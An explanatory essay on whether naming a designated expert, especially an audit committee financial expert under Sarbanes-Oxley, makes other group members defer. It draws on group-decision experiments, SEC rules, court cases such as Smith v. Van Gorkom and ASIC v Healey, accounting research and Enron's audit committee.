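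Groups usually do badly when each member knows only some of the relevant facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer in this situation than when every member had all the facts. Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, cite this research for the finding that groups give too much weight to shared information compared with what only one person knows.

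Part of the problem is due to chance and would occur even if no one were shy or deferential. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in the 1980s, pointed out that a fact known to n people has n chances of coming up. If each of them independently mentions it with probability p, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 30 percent, a fact that all five members know comes up 83 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one member knows.

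In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum tested whether naming experts helps group discussion. Groups of three students read about a murder and then discussed which of three suspects had committed it. Each student had extra clues about a different suspect. In some groups, the experimenters announced before the discussion which student knew more about each suspect. These groups brought up more of the clues that only one member had and identified the right suspect more often. Privately telling students that they would have extra clues about one suspect did not have the same benefit, so it seems to matter that the rest of the group knows who the experts are.

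This is the main evidence that naming experts can improve a discussion. When roles are announced, the student with the extra clues knows that it is her job to mention them, and the other two know whom to ask. The announcement may also make them more willing to believe a fact that nobody else can confirm. But every student in these groups was an expert on something. On a committee with one designated expert, the other four members get no guidance on what to contribute. The students' expertise also consisted only of extra clues, whereas a chemist on a real committee has a doctorate and a reputation, which may make the others more reluctant to speak.

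### When one adviser has the largest audience

Buechel and Mechtenberg's experiment on unequal audiences shows what can happen when most of the influence goes to one person. The groups had nine members. Five were experts, each with a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time, and four had no information. Some experts could send a recommendation to the uninformed members before a majority vote, in which people could also abstain. The researchers compared four arrangements:

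- No expert could advise anyone.
- Four experts each advised one person.
- Two experts each advised two people.
- One expert advised all four uninformed members, an arrangement called a star.

In the star network, if everyone follows the advice, the central expert controls five of the nine votes and decides alone. The group is then right 60 percent of the time. If the uninformed members abstain and only the five experts vote, the group is right 68 percent of the time.

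The participants, 189 students in Hamburg, partly understood this danger. Uninformed members who received a recommendation followed it 80 percent of the time when each adviser had one listener, but 52 percent of the time in the star. Experts also held back more when they had more listeners, passing on their signal 80 percent of the time with one listener and 61 percent with four.

These adjustments kept the loss small. Given the evidence in each group, decisions in the star had a 61 percent chance of being right on average, compared with 64 percent in the other arrangements. The evidence for a loss is weak, because the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after the researchers accounted for chance variation in the experts' signals.

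A second experiment by Buechel and Mechtenberg found a clearer loss. It had three experts who were right 80 percent of the time, four uninformed members, and four computer players that always recommended the same option. Listeners couldn't tell whether their adviser was an expert or a computer player. Expected accuracy was 73 percent in the star and averaged 79 percent in the other arrangements. Experts at the centre of the star no longer held back, and passed on their signal 92 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that these experts may have felt well informed compared with the biased players. An adviser on a committee who feels surrounded by less reliable people may also see little reason to limit their influence.

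Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a similar contrast with numerical estimates in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and could revise their answers after seeing the average answer of their network contacts. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate. People who started closer to the truth tended to change their answers less, so they pulled the others towards them. In centralised networks, where one person was in contact with everybody, the group's average moved towards that person's estimate and became more likely to move away from the truth.

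Neither study gave the central position to the person who knew the most, so both gave someone influence that their knowledge didn't justify. Committees usually choose their designated expert because that person does know more. Under Buechel and Mechtenberg's own theory, if the expert at the centre of their star were right 90 percent of the time and the other four experts 60 percent of the time, everyone should follow the central expert, whose opinion would deserve more weight than the other four combined. The experiments are therefore most relevant to committees that follow their expert on subjects the expert knows little about, as when a chemist advises on a supplier's finances.

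### Can an expert make a group talk more?

Having an expert can also give members a reason to talk. In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023) had groups of five in Rome decide which of two boxes a computer had chosen, based on balls drawn from it. Each ball indicated the right box 70 percent of the time. In the first nine rounds, every member drew one ball. In the last nine, one member, the expert, drew three. Members could chat before voting, either for free or at a cost of 20 or 60 points per minute, and a right decision earned each of them 100 points.

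When talking was free, nearly all groups talked. When it cost something and groups decided by majority vote, about half of the groups without an expert talked, compared with about 80 percent of those with one. Nearly every group that talked shared information about the balls. This makes sense because a short message can show whether the expert drew three balls of the same colour or a mix, which a single vote can't.

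The effect on decisions depended on the voting rule. Under the veto rule, the group chose one particular box unless all five members voted for the other. Under the consensus rule, the group made no decision unless all five agreed on a box. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions without and with an expert, not counting a failure to decide as wrong.

| Voting rule | Free talk | 20 points per minute | 60 points per minute |
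|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 26.7 → 17.8 | 32.3 → 19.0 | 24.1 → 15.9 |
| Consensus | 20.0 → 7.8 | 31.3 → 9.9 | 23.2 → 15.2 |
| Veto | 31.3 → 15.7 | 28.3 → 31.4 | 29.3 → 46.3 |

Groups with an expert had seven balls as evidence instead of five, so they should have made fewer mistakes even if they talked no better than groups without one. A stricter measure is how often a group chose the box that all its balls together favoured. Under majority rule, adding an expert hardly changed this share when talk was free, at about 95 percent, and raised it from 76 to 87 percent at the lower cost. Under the veto rule at the higher cost, the share fell from 71 to 55 percent. In their earlier summary of the results, *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022) concluded that experts increase communication "but not necessarily efficiency".

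Under the veto rule, a discussion began only if all five members wanted one, and any member could end it. At the higher cost, only about a fifth of the groups with an expert held a discussion. Most members therefore voted without knowing what the expert had seen, and any one of them could impose the default.

The rounds with a better-informed member always came second, so practice may explain some of the changes. The researchers also picked that member at random in each round and never called them an expert, so the results are only weak evidence of how groups treat someone with a title.

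Talking also takes time and effort outside the laboratory. Wilson's *Costly Communication in Groups* presents a model in which sending and receiving messages both have a cost. The best-informed members speak, the worst-informed listen, and members free-ride, so the group exchanges less information than would be best. This would be a problem for the battery committee, because the chemist, who is the best informed overall, would do the talking, and the head of purchasing, who knows one thing that the chemist doesn't, might decide that he has too little to add. Wilson's participants talked more than the theory predicts when costs were high, but they benefited less from it than they should have.

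### One expert for everything, or several?

Experts helped most clearly in the murder-mystery groups, where each member had a different field and everyone knew it. The battery committee could copy this by naming the head of purchasing as its authority on suppliers and the head of customer service as its authority on how riders charge their bikes, alongside the chemist. Reporting the factory move would then be the head of purchasing's job, and if he hadn't checked where the cells came from, his colleagues would know whom to blame. The assignment would also remove two of the usual conditions for loafing, because his contribution would be visible and unique.

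When members have separate fields of expertise, each expert's influence also stays closer to what that person knows. The committee can defer to the chemist on chemistry without deferring to her on the supplier's reliability. It still needs her to judge whether a change of factory could affect safety, but she can do that only once somebody has told her about the change.

Relying on a single expert can also work well. When one person's judgment is better than everyone else's combined, the others lose little by following it and have much less to read. The danger is greatest when the expert knows much more than the others about one part of the question and the committee assumes the same is true of the rest. The other members then have little reason to look for facts in their own fields, and the expert may not realise that anything is missing.

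The case for several experts rests on comparing different experiments. No experiment described here gave some groups one general expert and others several specialists, and then measured how much each member read and said. Splitting a subject into fields can also leave gaps. On the battery committee, for example, the use of cheap chargers falls partly under customer service and partly under chemistry, and each expert could assume that the other was looking into it.

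## What does the law ask of the financial expert and of the other members?

American securities law requires a public company to name one financial expert on its audit committee or explain why it has none. The title does not increase that person's legal duties or reduce those of the other members. Courts look instead at what directors knew and could have read. One court held a director with financial expertise liable while less knowledgeable colleagues paid nothing.

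### One name in the annual report

In Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to make companies disclose whether their audit committee has "at least 1 member who is a financial expert". Congress did not require companies to appoint one. It left the SEC to define the term and gave it four qualifications to consider.

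Under the SEC's rule (2003), a company's whole board decides whether any member of the audit committee qualifies as a financial expert. If someone does, the company must name that person in its annual report and disclose whether they are independent of management. If nobody does, it must explain why. The board can't refuse to decide, and the company can't just list every member's qualifications and leave investors to judge.

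An audit committee financial expert must have all five of these attributes:

- an understanding of financial statements and of generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules
- the ability to assess how those rules apply to estimates, accruals and reserves, which are amounts a company records before it has paid them or knows them exactly
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do
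- an understanding of internal controls, the procedures meant to keep financial reports accurate
- an understanding of what audit committees do

The SEC's first draft of the definition was much narrower, requiring direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts. More people commented on it than on any other part of the proposals. *Fortune* magazine pointed out that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, would not have qualified. The final version also admits people such as financial analysts and venture capitalists who have studied accounts closely. A chief executive may qualify too, but only after real involvement in accounting questions.

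The title of financial expert therefore covers people with very different knowledge. Trautman (2013), in *Who Qualifies as an Audit Committee Financial Expert*, reports that many experienced audit committee chairs think the expert should have done accounting work personally, not just supervised it. A member who defers to a former investment banker on a technical point about insurance reserves may be relying on someone who knows only a little more than she does.

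Some commenters wanted a committee to qualify if its members had the five attributes between them. The SEC refused because Congress had written "at least one member", which left "no doubt" that it meant an individual. The SEC cited no evidence that committees work better with one expert than with several partial ones. A company without an expert may still explain which attributes its various members have. The murder-mystery groups, with a different expert on each suspect, were closer to the committee the commenters proposed than to one with a single expert.

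The SEC also dropped a plan to make companies disclose the number and names of all their experts. Once a board has found one expert, it does not have to look for others. Naming additional experts is optional, so even a committee with three accountants can publicly name only one of them as its expert.

The definition has hardly changed since. The 7 August 2026 version, in the eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, lists the same five attributes, with slightly different wording for internal controls. It already excuses smaller companies from the disclosure in their first annual report after they register with the SEC.

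In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending that exemption to companies whose shares in outside hands are worth less than $2 billion, and to any company that has been reporting to the SEC for less than five years. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, put about 81 percent of public companies in this category. The practical effect would be much smaller than that figure suggests, because companies could omit the disclosure only in their first year, and most of the 81 percent are past it.

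The proposal was still open in November, when SEC staff met with an outside group about it, according to the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a separate proposal from that month, does not list the financial-expert rule among the rules it would amend.

### A title without extra liability

Many commenters in 2002 opposed naming the expert. They feared that courts would see the expert as more responsible than the other members for the committee's decisions, which would make the expert easier to sue. Some thought that putting the name in the annual report would increase that risk and scare off qualified candidates. Others objected that Congress had never asked for names.

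The SEC kept the requirement because it thought investors would benefit from the name and that section 407 would not serve its purpose without it. It added that the expert's identity would usually come out anyway. To deal with the fear of lawsuits, it wrote a safe harbour, a provision that protects people from liability in defined circumstances. This has three parts:

1. Being designated does not make someone an "expert" for any other legal purpose.
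2. The designation gives the expert no greater duties or liability than any other member of the committee and board.
3. The designation does not change the duties or liability of the other members.

The first part matters mainly because of section 11 of the Securities Act, under which directors can be liable for material errors in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Directors have a defence if they investigated with proper care. But where an outside expert, such as the auditor, has certified part of the document, directors need to do much less checking of that part.

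In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), for example, a banker who had just joined a company's board accepted the officers' assurances about its registration statement without checking them. The court excused him for errors in the figures the auditor had certified, but not for errors elsewhere. Without the safe harbour, audit committee members might have argued that their designated expert's review excused them, just as the auditor's certificate had excused him.

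The third part is the most relevant to over-deference, a danger the SEC evidently saw. In footnote 36 of its release, the SEC accepts that members may use the expert "as a resource on certain issues", but says they should carry out the committee's work together and "may not abdicate their responsibilities". Elsewhere it reminds all directors that they must inform themselves and look at information with a "critical eye" before acting on it.

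But the safe harbour only preserves the other members' existing duties. It does not specify how much they must read or require them to form a view before the expert speaks. The New York Stock Exchange does require every audit committee member to be financially literate, or to become so within a reasonable time, and Nasdaq requires members to be able to read and understand basic financial statements. A member can meet either standard and still leave all the difficult questions to the expert.

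### How far may a director rely on someone else?

State law sets most of a director's duties. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, quoted in National Law Review's *Does California Require "Reasonable Care" In A Board's Selection Of An Expert?* (2023), protects directors who rely on others in good faith. Good faith is the most important and trickiest condition, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

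This protection fits the rest of the board better than the audit committee. A director outside the committee can rely on the committee's report. A member can't very well rely on a committee she belongs to, and section 141(e) doesn't list individual fellow directors among the people a director may rely on. She would have to argue that her accountant colleague counts as "any other person" with relevant expertise. She would have to base that argument on what the colleague knows, because under the SEC's safe harbour the title of financial expert alone doesn't change anyone's duties.

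The best-known Delaware case on careless reliance is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), which the SEC cites on the need for a "critical eye". The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. They relied largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, and that section 141(e) protects "good faith, not blind, reliance".

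The threat to careless directors faded after 1986, when Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages to shareholders for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies adopted the exemption, and their directors will rarely pay anything for following an expert honestly but lazily. Reliance can still cause trouble. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that the *Rural Metro* decision by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, had left a gap in the protection of conscientious directors.

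### A director who knew too much to rely on the bank

In *In re Emerging Communications* (2004), the Court of Chancery considered the conduct of a director with special financial knowledge. Jeffrey Prosser controlled a telecommunications company in the US Virgin Islands and bought out its other shareholders at $10.25 a share, but the court later valued the shares at $38.05. A special committee of directors had recommended the price after the investment bank Houlihan Lokey judged it fair. Prosser had withheld the company's latest, more optimistic projections from the committee and the bank.

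Salvatore Muoio, a director who was not on the special committee, voted for the deal. He was a professional investor who knew the telecommunications industry well, and the court found that he knew the price was unfair, or at least had strong reasons to believe so. He understood the company's value at least as well as the bank did, so he could not use the bank's opinion as an excuse. He should have urged the board to reject the price. The court held him personally liable, along with Prosser and a director who was Prosser's lawyer. The members of the special committee, who had no comparable expertise, paid no damages.

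Muoio was in roughly the position of a battery chemist who reads an outside consultant's favourable report, suspects it is wrong, and votes for approval anyway. The ruling gives such an expert a strong reason to speak up, which helps the whole committee. But it may also make specialists reluctant to join boards, as commenters to the SEC had feared shortly before. The safe harbour would not have protected Muoio even if he had been a designated expert, because his liability came from what he knew rather than from a title.

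The other directors escaped liability partly because they knew less, so the ruling gives them a weaker incentive to inform themselves. A director could conclude that it is safer not to learn enough to doubt the experts, although deliberately avoiding the facts would make it hard to claim good faith.

### Must everyone read the accounts?

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia decided how much of their work directors may leave to others. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, sued seven directors and the chief financial officer of Centro, a shopping-centre group. The directors had approved annual accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of one company's short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also omitted US$1.75 billion in guarantees that the group had given for an associated company's short-term debts.

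The finance staff had prepared the accounts, a board committee had reviewed them, and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had also missed the errors. Justice Middleton still held that every director had breached their duties. He accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts and take advice on them, but held that they must also read the accounts themselves, understand them and compare them with what they know about the company.

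The directors already knew, or should have known from their work on the board, much of what was missing from Centro's accounts. They could have seen that debt due within a year was not long-term without an accountant's training, as long as they knew the basic difference between current and non-current liabilities and noticed that the figures did not match the loans they had been discussing. The auditor's approval was therefore weak evidence on this point, much as the chemist's recommendation is weak evidence about a factory move she hasn't heard of.

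The penalties were light. The court fined the former chief executive A$30,000, banned the former chief financial officer from managing companies for two years, and only declared that the non-executive directors had broken the law. But such a public finding can damage a professional director's reputation. The directors could not defend themselves by saying that the auditor had missed the problem too.

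### Do these rules reward deference?

Delaware law protects directors who honestly defer to the expert and know nothing that contradicts the expert. This protection is often sensible, but it also covers members who would have known of a contradiction if they had done their share of the reading. The SEC's rule forbids members to hand over their responsibilities but adds no penalty of its own. The Australian ruling discourages deference more because it makes reading the accounts part of every director's job.

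Cunningham (2008), in *Rediscovering Board Expertise*, is more worried about boards having too little expertise. He argues that the law has traditionally encouraged directors to be independent and discouraged them from being experts, and that this "may be backwards". He bases this on studies that link accounting expertise, but not independence, to less manipulation of reported earnings. In his view, independence and expertise conflict when a director's knowledge comes from being an insider, but an outside accountant can be both independent and expert. He also suggests the SEC reconsider its broad definition of a financial expert, because accounting knowledge seems more valuable than other financial expertise.

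Cunningham's argument supports putting accountants on audit committees, but it doesn't establish how the other members should treat them. A stricter definition of "financial expert" would make the designated expert more reliable and therefore more worth following. It would also widen the gap in expertise between that person and the other members, which could make them less willing to ask questions. Appointing two or three accountants would avoid some of this, since they could check each other, but the only credit companies get for doing so under the current rule is the option to name the additional experts.

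If the battery committee's members were directors, the head of purchasing would take the greatest legal risk by staying silent. He knows that the supplier changed factories, so he would find it hard to claim that he relied in good faith on advice that ignored the change, at least if he realised the change might matter. The lawyer who never asked for the safety certificates would probably not be liable in Delaware. Even the Centro ruling would not clearly apply to her, because the directors in that case failed to use information they had or should have had, while she did not ask for a document that nobody had given her.

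## Did financial experts make audit committees better at oversight?

Financial experts seem to have made some audit committees better at oversight, mainly at companies that already had good governance. The average effect is unclear, and researchers disagree about which kind of expert helps. Most researchers study companies' accounts or share prices rather than committee meetings, so they can't tell whether the other members did less once they had an expert.

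### More experts, but not many accountants

Large companies named financial experts quickly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), S&P 500 companies identified 832 financial experts on their boards in 2004, up from 146 a year earlier. The share of boards with at least one rose from 21 to 91 percent. Boards with experts named an average of 1.8, so many committees had more than one.

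Far fewer audit committees had an accountant than had a financial expert. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Changes in Financial Reporting Quality* (Rich, 2009) cites a survey of 178 large companies in which the share of audit committees with an accountant rose from 20 percent in 2002 to 38 percent in 2005. Boards could name people other than accountants as financial experts because the SEC defines the term broadly. Researchers therefore usually separate accounting experts, such as former auditors and finance chiefs, from other financial experts, such as investment bankers and chief executives.

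### What did investors expect from an expert?

Researchers can estimate how much investors value an expert by comparing the return on the company's shares in the few days around the appointment's announcement with the return they would expect from the market's movements. The difference is called the abnormal return. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, calculated three-day abnormal returns for the appointments of 702 outside directors to audit committees before the Act took effect. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to the appointment of other financial experts. The gains were concentrated at companies with relatively strong governance.

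Davidson, Xie and Xu (2004) also found that share prices rose when new members had financial expertise. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* covers 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies. In Germany, Kieback, Thomsen and Watrin (2022) found that investors reacted positively to financial experts who also knew the company's industry. This may be because such experts can check the accounts against what they know about the business.

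These price reactions reflect forecasts by investors who have never seen the committee meet. An accountant with a reputation to protect may refuse to join a company whose books look suspicious, so investors could take the appointment as a sign that the accounts are sound. The share price would then rise even if the accountant did nothing to improve oversight.

### Did the accounts get better?

Accounting is conservative when a company records likely losses promptly but waits for firmer evidence before it records gains. *Does the SOX Definition of an Accounting Expert Matter?* (Krishnan and Visvanathan, 2008) found that companies with financial expertise on the audit committee tended to have more conservative accounts. The sample was 929 observations from before the Act, each covering one company for one year.

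Many other studies use accruals, the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet been received or paid in cash. If the electric bicycle company delivers bicycles to shops in December and the shops pay in February, the sale counts towards this year's profit as an accrual. Every large company has accruals, but they involve judgments, such as how many shops will never pay. Managers can skew these judgments to make profits look higher or smoother than they are, which accountants call earnings management.

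Researchers look for earnings management by estimating abnormal accruals, which are the accruals that a company's circumstances don't explain. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, use a standard formula called the modified Jones model:

accruals = β₀ + β₁ × (1/assets) + β₂ × (change in revenue − change in unpaid customer bills) + β₃ × (property, plant and equipment) + ε

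They fit this formula separately to each industry in each year, and ε is the part left over for each company. For example, if the formula predicts accruals of 3 percent of the bicycle company's assets and the actual figure is 5 percent, its abnormal accruals are 2 percent of assets. Its managers may have inflated the profit, or it may have had an unusual year. The measure is noisy, and Badolato and colleagues note that it has very little relation to proven accounting violations.

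Rich tested whether accounts improve after an accountant joins the audit committee, using abnormal accruals and two other measures. One was how strongly the share price responds to unexpected profits, since investors should react more to profits they trust. The other was how closely accruals match the cash the company receives and pays. Rich compared the three years before and after each of 1,590 appointments of accountants and non-accountants to audit committees between 2003 and 2005.

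On average, the accounts did not improve after an accountant joined the committee, but they improved more at companies with strong governance than at those with weak governance on all three measures. Rich judged governance by features of the board and audit committee and by how much of the company large institutions owned. Well-governed companies that appointed an accountant also reported more cautiously, using more accruals that lowered their reported profit.

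This fits the share-price reactions that Defond and colleagues found. An accountant may need colleagues who support her, and managers who have to answer to the board, before her objections matter. But Rich reports that Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*. They found that expertise and other good governance work as substitutes, so an expert adds less where governance is already strong.

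The advantage of accountants over other financial experts may also have faded. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, found that in the years after the Act took effect, accounting experts monitored financial reporting no better than other financial experts did. Even former audit partners, who had led audits for accounting firms, did no better as a group. Only former audit partners who had joined their committees before the Act were consistently associated with better reporting.

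Szerwo suggests that more recent appointments diluted the earlier benefit. Companies that wanted an accountant before the law encouraged it may have been more willing to listen to one. Rich warns that some companies may appoint experts only to comply with the disclosure rule. But Szerwo compares accountants with other financial experts, so the result doesn't mean a committee would do equally well with no expert.

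### Knowing accounting and being able to challenge the boss

Badolato and colleagues argue that an audit committee needs both the knowledge to spot a problem and the standing to confront the company's managers about it. They studied 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008 and measured expertise as the share of committee members with a background in accounting, finance or supervising people who prepare accounts. This share rose from 48.7 to 59.5 percent over the period, or from about 1.9 to 2.2 members per committee.

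Their measure of status combines seats on other public companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. They compared the committee's average on each with the average for the chief executive and finance chief. A committee had high relative status if its lead over management exceeded the median on all three. The number of such committees fell between 2001 and 2008, partly because accountants tend to have lower status than other directors.

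The main outcome was accounting irregularities, meaning years in which a company faced fraud charges from the authorities or a shareholder lawsuit over false accounts that ended in a settlement. These occurred in 2.8 percent of company-years. Expertise alone had no significant relation to irregularities, but expertise combined with high relative status was associated with fewer of them. Badolato and colleagues estimated the reduction for high-status committees at 0.5 percentage points, or 1.3 points in a smaller sample with more data on each company's governance.

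The 0.5-point figure applies to a high-status committee made up entirely of experts, which is unusual. It combines an increase of 2.1 points for high status with a decrease of 2.6 points for high status together with expertise. The researchers measured expertise as a share of members, so the full decrease applies only if every member is an expert. If 55 percent are experts, which was about average, the same rough arithmetic gives an increase of 0.7 points. High status starts to help only when about four in five members are experts. The result is better evidence about committees full of respected experts than about a single expert among laypeople.

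Abnormal accruals showed a similar pattern, although expertise also helped on its own. Honest accounting errors were not significantly related to expertise, either alone or combined with status. Badolato and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because a committee's standing should matter most when managers deliberately mislead it.

The status of the whole committee made a detectable difference to irregularities, but the status of its chair did not. The researchers quote a British finance director who described his company's audit committee members as strong characters and said that "no one would dream of pulling a fast one on any of them". If managers behave better because they fear questions from several directions, a committee that leaves the questions to one expert loses some of that protection.

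Badolato and colleagues also looked at each kind of expertise separately. They found that experience of supervising people who prepare accounts, typically as a chief executive, reduced irregularities when combined with status, but accounting and finance backgrounds did not. The studies in which accountants helped most looked at share prices and cautious accounting rather than irregularities, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Accountants may be good at improving routine estimates, while former chief executives may be better at stopping dishonest ones.

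### How a gain can hide a loss

All these studies measure the net effect of adding an expert, which combines what the expert contributes with any change in what the others do. Suppose the accounts contain a serious error, and each of five ordinary committee members independently has a 20 percent chance of catching it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2 percent. Then an accountant with a 50 percent chance of catching the error replaces one of them. The table shows how the committee's chance of catching it depends on the other four.

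| Who is on the committee | Chance for each ordinary member | Chance that the committee catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary members | 20% | 67.2% |
| An accountant and four members who work as hard as before | 20% | 79.5% |
| An accountant and four members who work less | 15% | 73.9% |
| An accountant and four members who work much less | 10% | 67.2% |

If the four ordinary members become half as likely to catch the error when the accountant joins, they lower the committee's chances of catching it by about 12 percentage points, as much as the accountant raises them. A researcher who looked only at the accounts would see no effect and could conclude that accountants are useless on audit committees. If the others slacken less, the researcher finds a gain of almost 7 points and may not suspect that it could have been larger.

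Rich's average of no improvement could mean that the accountants had little influence on managers, or that they helped but the other committee members put in less effort. Similarly, results may have been better at well-governed companies because the accountants there had more influence, or because the other members kept up their effort.

Badolato and colleagues cite 2002 research by McDaniel, Martin and Maines, who found that financially literate people such as chief executives were better than accounting experts at identifying accounting issues that don't recur from year to year. If the chief executives on a committee leave the accounts to the accountant, the committee may miss some of these issues.

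How companies and experts choose each other can also bias the results. Rich points out that accountants may prefer to join companies whose accounts are already good, which would make the accountants look more effective than they are. Badolato and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite bias. When committee membership changed, expertise rose more at companies with a higher predicted risk of irregularities.

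Rich compared each company with its own past, which controls for stable differences between companies but not for changes that happen alongside the appointment, such as a new auditor or finance chief. Even a perfect correction for how companies choose their experts would only give a better estimate of the net effect.

### One expert or several?

Rich also checked whether each new accounting expert was the committee's first. A first accountant might bring a skill the committee lacked, or it might take two or three before managers feel any pressure to listen. The evidence partly supports the first possibility, because well-governed companies had better accounts after appointing their first accounting expert, but poorly governed ones did not.

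This is some evidence that one accountant can be enough to improve a committee. The other members at the well-governed companies may have put in less effort, but the result suggests that any such drop was smaller than the accountant's contribution. It doesn't show that a second accountant would make the others work harder.

### What members report about their own work

Interviews and surveys give more direct evidence of what happens in the committee. In *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal interviewed 42 members of American audit committees. Many said they tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and avoided joining committees that exist mainly for show. But one committee chair said that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". Someone who believes this has little reason to look for fraud, whether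 or not the committee includes an accountant.

Another survey, *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), asked members how their committees oversee the procedures that keep accounts accurate. Committees spent the most time on the company's general attitude to control and on whether anyone checks that the procedures work. They spent the least on how information moves through the company and on specific controls over revenue. A member with sales experience might know more about revenue than the accountant does, for instance about customers who return goods after the end of the year. The survey doesn't show whether members spend less time on this oversight when one of them is an expert.

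None of the studies described here followed the same committee members before and after a colleague became the designated expert, so they provide no direct evidence on whether naming a financial expert makes the other members read less, ask fewer questions or dissent less.

### Enron's accounting professor

The energy company Enron, then the seventh largest public company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, had chaired its six-member audit committee for more than ten years. He was close to an ideal financial expert, although the Act did not yet exist and the law gave him no special title.

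The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) draws on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents. The investigators found little sign that directors had challenged management or asked tough questions. Votes were nearly always unanimous, and directors could remember only two instances of dissent. Some directors spent two days preparing for a meeting, while others spent two hours.

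In February 1999, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the audit committee a one-page document that rated several areas of the company's accounting as high risk. A lawyer for one of the auditors present said the auditors described some practices as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". Jaedicke later said he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits. No member objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

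The committee also had to review Enron's dealings with LJM, a group of investment partnerships that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, managed and partly owned. Fastow could profit at Enron's expense, so the board had set up special controls. At the first annual review, in February 2000, members received one page describing eight deals, each in ten words or fewer. They discussed it with the chief accounting officer for 15 to 30 minutes. Nobody asked to see the approval forms, which were usually only a few pages long.

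The second review took about as long and covered twelve deals on two pages. The largest item was "Raptors I, II, III, IV", complex transactions meant to protect Enron from losses on its investments. Directors later insisted that they had known of only three Raptors, but they could have noticed the fourth by reading the list carefully, without any training in accounting.

Members rarely looked for information outside meetings. Jaedicke seldom spoke to Andersen between meetings, and none of the other members the investigators interviewed had ever contacted the firm about Enron outside an official meeting.

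The record only weakly supports the idea that the other members left the accounting to Professor Jaedicke. John Wakeham, another member, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. The investigators thought that only one of the six members had limited familiarity with complex accounting. Enron's finance committee, which included neither Jaedicke nor Wakeham in 2001, reviewed the same two-page list of deals about as quickly and just as superficially.

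The directors mostly said they had relied on management, Andersen and Enron's outside lawyers. Even the accountants on the committee did so. Wakeham worried that Andersen was too close to Enron's managers, but he still believed the accounting was acceptable because Andersen had approved it. The whole committee seems to have deferred to the auditor. Andersen had a financial reason to keep Enron happy, since Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000.

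Jaedicke argued in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Dr. Robert K. Jaedicke* (2002), that the committee was "entitled to rely" on its auditors and managers. He regularly offered Andersen a chance to speak without managers in the room, and Andersen said in those sessions that it was comfortable with the accounting. He also quoted Alan Greenspan, who had told Congress that as an audit committee member he "did not know what questions to ask" a finance chief to find out what was going wrong.

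Jaedicke has a point that Andersen withheld information from the audit committee. On 5 February 2001, fourteen Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. A week later, Andersen told the committee that it had found no material weaknesses in Enron's controls. But this excuses the committee only for what it could not have known, and Andersen had told it repeatedly that the accounting was risky. The members could also have asked for the approval forms at any time.

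Enron's audit committee failed badly with a distinguished accounting expert as its chair. Nobody knows how the same members would have behaved under a different chair, so the case can't establish that the expert caused the failure. The investigators still recommended that the chair of every audit committee have expertise in accounting or financial management. That may be a sensible rule, but Enron's chair already had this expertise.

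### A study that could separate the two effects

Researchers could still try to use the change in the law to separate the effect of the expert's title from the effect of the expertise. Some companies brought an accountant onto the audit committee for the first time, while others already had one and only had to announce the title. At the companies that already had one, the designation changed but the committee's knowledge stayed the same. If the other members of those committees then asked fewer questions than members of committees that had not yet named anyone, the title itself probably made them defer.

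The obstacle is that minutes often summarise a discussion without recording who asked what, and after more than twenty years few people will remember. Researchers would do better to collect new data from companies that agree to take part. Many directors now read their papers in software that can log which documents each of them opens, and an observer could note who questions the managers and the auditor.

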